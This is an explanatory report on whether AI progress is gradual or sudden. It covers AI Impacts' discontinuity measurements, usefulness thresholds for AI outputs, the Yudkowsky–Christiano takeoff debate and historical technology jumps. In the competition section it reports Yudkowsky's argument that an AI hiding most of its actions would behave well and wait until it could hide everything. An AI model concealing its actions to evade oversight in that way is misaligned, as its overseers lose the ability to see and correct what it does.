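# Whether AI Progress Is Gradual or Sudden, and Which AI Abilities Already Have Economic Use

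## What counts as gradual, sudden and economically useful

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and researchers disagree about whether the improvement is gradual or sudden. Some think abilities rise steadily, so past results roughly predict future ones. Others think abilities arrive in jumps, so that a task no system could do one year becomes easy the next. A separate question is which abilities are already good enough to be worth paying for. People often confuse the two questions because a tool can seem to have jumped in ability when it becomes worth buying, even if it got only slightly better.

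The shape matters because it determines how much warning people get. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, connects large jumps with three possibilities: that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a single act of deployment matters more than all the others, and that events take the world by surprise. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

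### Language models and how people test them

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different numerical strengths, called weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next fragment. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model learns things like grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict the text, without anyone programming them in.

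Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers can plot ability against either time or training compute, and a curve that is smooth on one plot may not be smooth on the other.

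Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. They let it attempt tasks, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and the weights shift towards whatever earned the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easy to generate many rewards. This process largely produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. This change in the source of progress is a reason to check whether the rate has also changed, but it doesn't show that it has.

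An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act with little human help. It can search the web, run programs, keep notes, and use the result of each step to choose the next. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reported in June that most use of its models had been conversation a year earlier, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long agent tasks.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes saturated once the frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given date) all score near the top, and can then no longer be used to tell them apart. Two attempts to get around this are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can finish.

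### Jumps, changes of pace and smooth growth

A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, is a single advance that puts a measure well above where its earlier trend pointed. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals:

*size in years = (new value − value the earlier trend predicts) ÷ earlier rise per year*

Suppose a measure stood at 40, 50 and 60 points in three successive years. The trend predicts 70 for the fourth year, but a new system scores 85. That is 15 points above a trend that rises 10 points a year, so the score came 1.5 years early, which is the size of the discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reaches the same figure by taking the progress since the last reading (25 points, or 2.5 years' worth) and subtracting the one year that passed. Oddly, this means that a measure that stands still for a century and then makes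 up all the lost ground at once shows no discontinuity, because it has only returned to its old trend.

AI Impacts records a discontinuity only when a jump equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and counts it as large at a hundred years. It calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it. The ten- and hundred-year thresholds suit ships and bridges, which have centuries of records, but many AI benchmarks are only a few years old. A jump of 1.5 years would fall far below AI Impacts' threshold but could still upset a school's or software firm's plans for the following year.

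The formula also fails for anything that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which by the formula is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes these cases as common and uninteresting, and the same caution applies to claims that an AI "suddenly" did what no machine had done before. Earlier systems had usually already made progress on some broader measure, and a jump that matters should appear on that measure too.

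A change of pace is a lasting change in the slope of a trend. In the example above, nobody can tell in the fourth year whether the score of 85 is a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. If the next scores are 95 and 105, it was a jump, and the old rate of 10 points a year has resumed from a higher level. If they are 110 and 135, the yearly rise has gone from 10 points to 25. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to keep the old trend after one surprising point and switch to a faster one after two in a row.

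The pace of progress can also change without a jump, which makes the change easy to miss. If a measure that rose 10 points a year starts rising 15, the first yearly reading is only 5 points above the old trend. That is half a year's progress at the old rate, and most people would put it down to noise. After ten years the measure is 50 points above the old trend, whereas the one-off jump of 15 points would still leave it only 15 points above. In one historical case, the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

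Growth can also be fast but smooth. A quantity that doubles every year gains more each year than in all previous years combined, but it follows one rule throughout, so someone who found the rule early could have predicted every later value. One can therefore expect AI progress to be explosive but contain no discontinuities.

### The same numbers on two scales

How abrupt such growth looks depends on the graph. The series below doubles every year.

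| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (height on an ordinary scale) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Rise since the year before | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Doublings since year 0 (height on a logarithmic scale) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the curve stays nearly flat for half the period and then rises steeply, with half of the total rise in the last year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same numbers form a straight line, and year 8 looks like any other year.

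The choice also affects how jumps are measured. Against a doubling trend, the value in year 8 is exactly on schedule and the discontinuity is zero. Against a straight line through years 0 and 7, the same data give a discontinuity of about six years, because the average rise was about 18 a year and the last year brought 128. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. That is a judgement, and it can change the result greatly. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic one, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising. Even careful people measuring the same thing can get different results. One AI Impacts page puts a jump in computer chess in 2007 at a bit over five years, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in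 chess AI*, using the same Swedish ratings, reports a jump of four years in 2008.

No scale is right for every purpose. If a model's score on a test rises from 90% to 99%, the nine-point gain seems modest after a climb from 20% to 90%. But its errors have fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred, and that is the larger change for someone who has to catch the errors.

### From capability to use

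Whether progress looks gradual or sudden depends as much on what is measured as on the scale. AI Impacts lists several possible measures for the cotton gin, including the cotton a machine can clean per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton that users clean per worker per day, and the number of gins in existence. A new design could double the first without changing the other two.

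AI needs similar distinctions. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The usefulness threshold is the quality or reliability at which an output becomes worth using without redoing it. Adoption is the extent to which people and firms use a capability in practice. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a longer sequence, from methods and capabilities to products, early adoption and then adaptation, as habits and organisations change. Here, language models are a capability, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Narayanan argues that tests of models cannot show whether the products are useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls part of this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do well in controlled tests and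 worse in real conditions. In some simulated settings, AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians, but the report's experts still considered them too unreliable and inconsistent for the clinic.

The threshold depends on the job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI outputs from 1 to 9 on how a manager would receive them. A rating of 1 to 3 means the output needs substantial or complete rework, 4 to 6 means it helps but needs editing, and 7 or above means it is usable as it stands. Within that top range, 7 is minimally sufficient, 8 is as good as an average worker's output, and 9 is better. Across the 41 models tested, 60% of outputs reached 7, about 50% reached 8 and 27% reached 9, so raising the threshold from 7 to 9 more than halves the share that counts as useful. These are not shares of all work,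 because the study only included tasks where a model had already looked likely to save time.

A smooth rise in capability can abruptly change whether an AI is worth using once it crosses a threshold. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, an AI draft takes no time to produce, and a worker must check the draft and redo the job if it is bad. The draft saves time on average only if its chance of being good exceeds the checking time divided by the time by hand. With 12 minutes of checking, a model that succeeds 20% of the time breaks even. With 48 minutes, it must succeed 80% of the time. On that second job, a model that succeeds 75% of the time adds three minutes on average, and one that succeeds 85% of the time saves three. This ten-point improvement changes the sensible policy from never using the model to always using it. The required success rate is higher still if bad drafts do damage that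 checking may miss.

Long tasks can sharpen the effect. If a job has ten steps and an error at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Mertens and colleagues call the resulting pattern "crashing waves". Success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the model can move tasks within a range of lengths from near-certain failure to near-certain success. In "rising tides", by contrast, success depends only weakly on length, and each improvement raises success a little on tasks of all lengths. Their ratings fit rising tides better. The ten-step calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it may understate success on real tasks.

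Programmers described something like a threshold at the end of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that many much harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but it clearly distinguishes a small improvement in the models from a large increase in their usefulness. The software author Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, adds that the Christmas break then gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models.

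Adoption is usually slower than that. Someone has to build a product, people have to hear of it and learn it, and firms have to rearrange work around it. AI Impacts points out that although software is cheap to copy, a new program generally replaces one that is only slightly worse, so few people are in a hurry to switch. If a tool crosses the threshold for every firm on the same day, and a tenth of the firms still without it adopt it each year, 41% will have it after five years. Adoption also doesn't prove that a tool is useful, since people try tools out of curiosity or because an employer tells them to. Anthropic's researchers measure capability and use separately for each occupation. Theoretical exposure is the share of its tasks that a language model could do, and observed exposure is the share that the researchers already see people doing with Claude.

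AI use can be automation, where AI does a task without human correction, or augmentation, where AI helps a person who still does the task or corrects the result. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Axios gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation. Researchers distinguish the two in different ways. Mertens and colleagues judge the output, counting a rating of 7 or more as potential automation whatever the worker then does with it. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 instead uses the user's behaviour, and counts a conversation as augmentation if the person learns something, gets feedback or works on the task over several rounds. If a user got a perfect first draft and still revised it with the AI over several rounds, Mertens and colleagues would count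 it as potential automation and Anthropic would count it as augmentation.

The form can also depend on the product more than on the task. In Anthropic's June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the company's chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its agent for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had one human instruction.

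## The theoretical arguments for jumps and for steady growth

Long before anyone could test AI on paid work, a few people tried to work out by argument alone how it would progress. Much of their debate concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The debate started with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work. That machine could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

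Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the intelligence explosion to be sudden. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts that he and Yudkowsky republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived and extended Hanson's side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about it in an online chat. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

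### The step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for jumps compares humans with chimpanzees. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, and that natural selection cannot have added many genes in the short time since the two lines split. Yet chimpanzees have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Brains that evolved to chip flint handaxes and outwit rivals were general enough to build nuclear plants without further biological change. He concludes that at least one small change in the design of a mind produces a huge change in what it can do. AI researchers might find a similar change, and the system built just before it might give little sign that it was coming.

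In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks most of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work, although human brains are also about four times as large. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong pressure, so if size had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster. He also sees no sign that progress was getting harder, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

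Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other traits change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise steadily. AI Impacts adds that someone who had bred chimpanzee-sized brains for humanlike achievement would probably have got something humanlike but somewhat worse. It also doubts that early humans were so far ahead in survival and reproduction, and suggests that much of human success may come from language and shared inventions rather than from cleverer individuals.

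This reply might seem to require that developers try every simple but powerful improvement, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether they do. A commenter there answered that what a search selects for matters more than how skilled the search is. Culture did little for an ape's fitness in the short run, so evolution did not select for it, but even a clumsy search for usefulness would have.

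Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people aim directly at general ability, but he denies that it has to be smooth. That is fair, though one case can only show that jumps exist. It is little evidence of how often a search for useful systems would encounter one.

### One missing insight or thousands of small ones

Perhaps intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found yet. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in one step or a few, and if it is also valuable, each step will be large. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect this of intelligence, including that evolution found it fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go may be most of those needed for other intellectual work. Some people think that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already is the simple core. In that case, further progress will come mostly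 from adding hardware, which usually happens gradually.

Hanson thinks useful tools rarely depend on a few insights. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the key ideas long before almost anyone else and applied them to improving its own work, making it about as close to a self-improving system as a group of people can get. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among many builders and users.

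Hanson calls a design "lumpy" when its quality depends on a few crucial choices, and he expects lumpier designs to produce larger gaps between competitors. Leaks of information narrow these gaps, and he thinks they are the main reason that farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than some earlier innovations, such as the form of life whose rivals, if any, left no trace.

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialised AI systems that would trade knowledge and skills and grow together with the rest of the economy. He thought this unlikely because human skill in one field draws on the whole mind, so a system that did biology research as people do could also learn many other jobs. To expect otherwise, he wrote, is like expecting a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He also thought that AIs with different designs would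 find it hard to exchange what they had learned. In their breadth, the language models of the 2020s look more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, since a single model translates, writes programs and drafts reports, but this doesn't show that their breadth came from one insight.

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example was AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. He said it added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in Go. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been setting the records, and he estimated that this one equalled a few years of progress. He expects general ability to arrive early, in a weak form, because if it is valuable, designers will give up speed or pay more to get it as soon as they can.

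Yudkowsky found that plausible, but thought it overlooked an important difference between AIs and our ancestors, who could not write code when they began to think in general ways. An AI could already have superhuman skills, learned from huge amounts of data, when it became general, so it could be dangerous while its general reasoning was still crude.

AI Impacts finds the missing-insight argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. The argument would need evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

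### Chain reactions

Another argument is that AI progress could be sudden without any single great discovery, if each improvement in an AI helps it find the next. The outcome would then depend on how much further improvement each one brings. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

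A tiny difference in *k* is enough. Start with 1,000 neutrons and let the process run for 10,000 rounds:

*k* = 0.999: 1,000 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.05 neutrons

*k* = 1.001: 1,000 × 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22 million neutrons

The number of neutrons doesn't jump when *k* passes 1, though. At a *k* of 1.001, it grows by only about 10% in the first hundred rounds. In this report's terms, crossing the threshold is a change of pace, and whether anyone has time to react depends on how long a round takes. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because its chain reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that uranium releases late. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

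Yudkowsky uses the reactor to separate three possibilities, and says he doesn't mean that AI must behave like uranium. With *k* below 1, each gain makes a smaller one possible and self-improvement dies out. With *k* slightly above 1, AI grows as the world economy does, only faster. With *k* well above 1 and short rounds, it explodes. He expects an explosion because an AI could rewrite its own program or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Some AIs would fall in between and improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he thinks that range is narrow and an AI would soon leave it.

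Christiano answers that an AI mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Human researchers have already started the process, and AI should overtake them as a source of progress when it is roughly as fast as they are. He told Yudkowsky it would be odd if people still did most of the work right up until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He imagines AI doubling the whole field's speed, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

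Steady growth can still become too fast to control. If AI's abilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. All but the first happen in the second year, even though the pattern never changes. Yudkowsky adds that the mediocre self-improver could come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

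AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Hanson counts at most three times in history when a burst of mutually improving tools substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. These are good reasons not to infer an explosion just because a feedback loop exists. But estimating *k* for AI would require measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

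### Spare hardware

Plentiful computing power could make a software breakthrough more abrupt. Developing AI involves searching for a good design, training a system, and running it. If the search takes far more computing than the training, and the training far more than the running, then whoever finds the design will already have enough computers to train the system quickly and run huge numbers of copies. Yudkowsky stresses that developers can also make a working AI larger by giving it a hundred times as many chips, while nobody can enlarge a person's brain that much.

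AI Impacts accepts that spare hardware can amplify a jump but doesn't see how it could start one. If someone had produced human-level software when AI Impacts wrote its review, in or before 2018, it might have spread very fast because it would have been so much better than what the world's computers were already running. But that software would itself have been a jump, since a new program is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces. And if extra hardware gave outsized gains, developers would have bought it earlier.

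The argument has probably weakened since then. Training runs are already so large that it is harder to surprise the field just by using more chips. But a new method that got much more out of each chip could be run on the enormous stock of chips that already exists.

### Competition and the slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff Speeds* is that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI will affect the economy and military power nearly as much. People will see this coming and invest heavily, so someone will build the weaker system as soon as it is profitable. The world will therefore already be changing radically by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

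He argues that if someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half of *X* to train one that could merely transform the world, because the owner would earn six months of extraordinary profits.

AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason why value for money might rise more smoothly than technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers whose guns reached only 100 metres per second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to pass that threshold. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay a much higher price for a much better gun, so value for money would hardly jump. AI Impacts doesn't know how well history supports this.

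Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might not have 95% of the ability, and a system with 95% of the ability might not have even a tenth of the effect. For example, no digital currency with almost all of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI's own choices could also make its behaviour change suddenly, even if its ability to hide its actions grew smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well and wait, but once it could hide everything, it might act at once.

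Yudkowsky also doubts that competitors will invest in the right approach. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that innovation depends on "secrets", things that few people know but more could. Yudkowsky says Christiano's argument relies on there being no secrets about how to build powerful AI. If there are, someone might spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even while the industry spends far more on other approaches. Similarly, plenty of people were investing in travelling machines when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but very little of that money went into aeroplanes.

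Christiano agrees that progress can jump in neglected fields, and that a single project can leap ahead when it adopts a technique it lacked. But he doesn't expect such leaps at the frontier, where developers have already made the easy gains. His confidence depends on investment growing gradually. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

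This seems the best argument for steady growth, because it identifies a mechanism and the conditions under which that mechanism should fail. It applies to abilities that people can recognise as valuable and are already paying to improve. It gives much less reason to expect steady growth in an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

### How fast a slow takeoff is

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, which is everything the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

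The word "complete" matters because, if the four years did not have to finish first, almost any takeoff would count as slow. When output doubles in a single year, it has normally also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day.

In 2021 Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4% a year. The table shows what shorter doubling times would mean.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
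|---|---|
| About 20 years | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A world that barely met the definition could double its output in four years and again in the fifth. Its economy would quadruple in five years, which takes about 40 years at 3.5% growth. A government that passed one budget a year would have four or five chances to respond.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar result from a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Hanson's version of gradual growth is also fast. He has predicted that an economy with machine intelligence would take between a month and a year to double.

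Christiano described slow takeoff as AI having a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because people who expect slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later. The impact would come earlier relative to superintelligence, but not necessarily at an earlier date.

Another weakness of the definition is that world output depends on adoption as well as capability. If AI improved steadily but regulators kept it out of most industries until late in its development, output might go straight from normal growth to a one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast under the definition. Christiano accepted a similar point. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started to.

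### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano differ

In the chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected better coding assistants and other useful systems before takeoff, and both thought AI could eventually improve extremely fast. They disagreed about whether the system that takes off would be a stronger version of something already in wide use, as Christiano believed. He argued that if a system could transform itself in a day, then one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky thought the system could be a strange prototype from outside the mainstream of the industry, with no profitable predecessor that did nearly the same thing.

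They also disagreed about what to assume where the evidence doesn't settle the question. AI Impacts starts from the low rate of large discontinuities across all technologies and looks for reasons to treat AI as an exception. It found none of the arguments convincing, though it treats the question as open. Yudkowsky objects to this starting point. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he complains that everyone picks a different comparison: Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online critic chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Because each person finds a different comparison obvious, he thinks AI is probably too unlike all of them. This is a reasonable objection, but it also weakens his own comparisons with chimpanzees and reactors. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit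 to limited data and can easily go wrong.

### What each side expected to see first

Christiano made the more definite forecasts. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming well before the most powerful systems existed. He thought Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming model, might quickly reach an income below $10 million a year and then double it every year. He expected AI to pass slowly through the range of human skill in many fields and, once it matched people, its impact to double in about a year rather than in weeks. He guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected those sums to reach trillions. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end.

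Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay near its usual path until very late, mainly because of regulation. He noted that designing a vaccine already took about a day, while getting permission to sell it took years. He said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's model. But his view is hard to test before the event, because he would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if it had improved greatly in two and programmers everywhere had adopted it.

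In 2008 he had gone further, predicting that an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human would not stop there. He also predicted that programmers could not push an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself to human level and beyond with its ability rising smoothly and no intelligence explosion. He allowed that they might push one smoothly as far as average human ability, but said this would count somewhat against his view. Today's language models, which developers train in stages, look more like the AI that programmers improve than the one that improves itself.

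Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet on Codex's income, which Christiano would win if it grew smoothly and Yudkowsky if it was "jumpier". They soon saw that income might not track ability. Programmers might adopt a tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, and competition might keep sellers' income far below what their products were worth to users. Occasional releases would also make income rise in steps even if the underlying progress were smooth. They left the terms open that night and later bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad instead.

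## What the history of technology shows about jumps

AI Impacts expects fairly smooth progress in AI mainly because it thinks large jumps are rare in technology generally. Its researchers spent several years checking this historical claim.

### How the researchers looked for jumps

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. AI Impacts says it asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good examples, and searched Google Images for steep graphs. It then looked for historical data on something measurable about each technology, and often had to settle for whatever was available. The main results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. At the end of 2019, about fifty suggestions had not been examined or finished.

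For each new point in a trend, the researchers calculated the past rate of progress as the average rate between two earlier points. They chose the starting point by judgement. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, they might compare a 1992 reading only with the climb since 1967. Otherwise, a single change of pace could be counted as a new jump at every later point.

Most of the apparent jumps did not count as robust because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to give a reliable trend. For example, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to be over a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects they only look that way because it lacks data on earlier machines. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 was only 10 to 25 years ahead.

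Ten events produced robust jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
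| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The material YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

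Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 moved some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to count as robust.

### Nuclear weapons and the telegraph

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to just under twice its power, or about two doublings. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That added another eleven doublings, which would have taken more than five thousand years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about seven thousand years. A straight-line trend gives more than three thousand.

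Nuclear weapons brought such a large jump in explosive power because atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that this difference in energy is unrelated to Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a reactor, which is about how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from inert to active.

Spending on nuclear weapons also jumped. Physicists came to think a nuclear bomb was plausible only around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on building one, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. It may have spent so much because people foresaw a technological jump, and there was little point in spending small sums each year on a weapon that required a huge investment. Christiano's argument for smooth progress relies on investment growing gradually,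 so he would expect it to fail in cases like this.

The jump disappears when measured by value for money. In 2014 dollars, each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but they don't suggest that nuclear explosives suddenly offered much better value.

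The size of the telegraph's jump also depends on the measure. Before the first cable, messages between New York and London took over a week by sea, even on the fastest ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares speeds for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length, and finds that the first cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend. But the cable took about sixteen hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after six weeks, and nobody laid a lasting one until 1866.

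### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten largest jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, where steady improvement in a technology could cause a sudden jump in the record. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther in the years after 1903, but they couldn't affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so the first to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone who had tracked the speed of rockets separately could have predicted this.

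Other jumps came from unusual motives. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Its shells went far higher than earlier ones largely because few people had wanted to fire shells that high.

These cases fit a broader pattern. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. None of the six measures of product performance had a jump of a hundred years. This supports Christiano's view that progress is steadier in whatever people are paying for. The contrast is probably exaggerated, though, because the product features include several overlapping measures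 of building height, so the same pyramid counts more than once.

Jumps also tended to coincide with changes of pace. The researchers noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. This was a quick count, but it suggests that after one surprising result, people should take the possibility of a faster trend seriously, even if they wait for a second such result before treating it as the most likely outcome.

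### How much this says about AI

AI Impacts chose the 38 trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology. However, it may have missed some jumps because it did not examine every trend over its whole history.

Even with perfect sampling, the data would give several different base rates:

- 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of a century or more.
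- The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years.
- About 14% of the total progress in an average trend came from such jumps.

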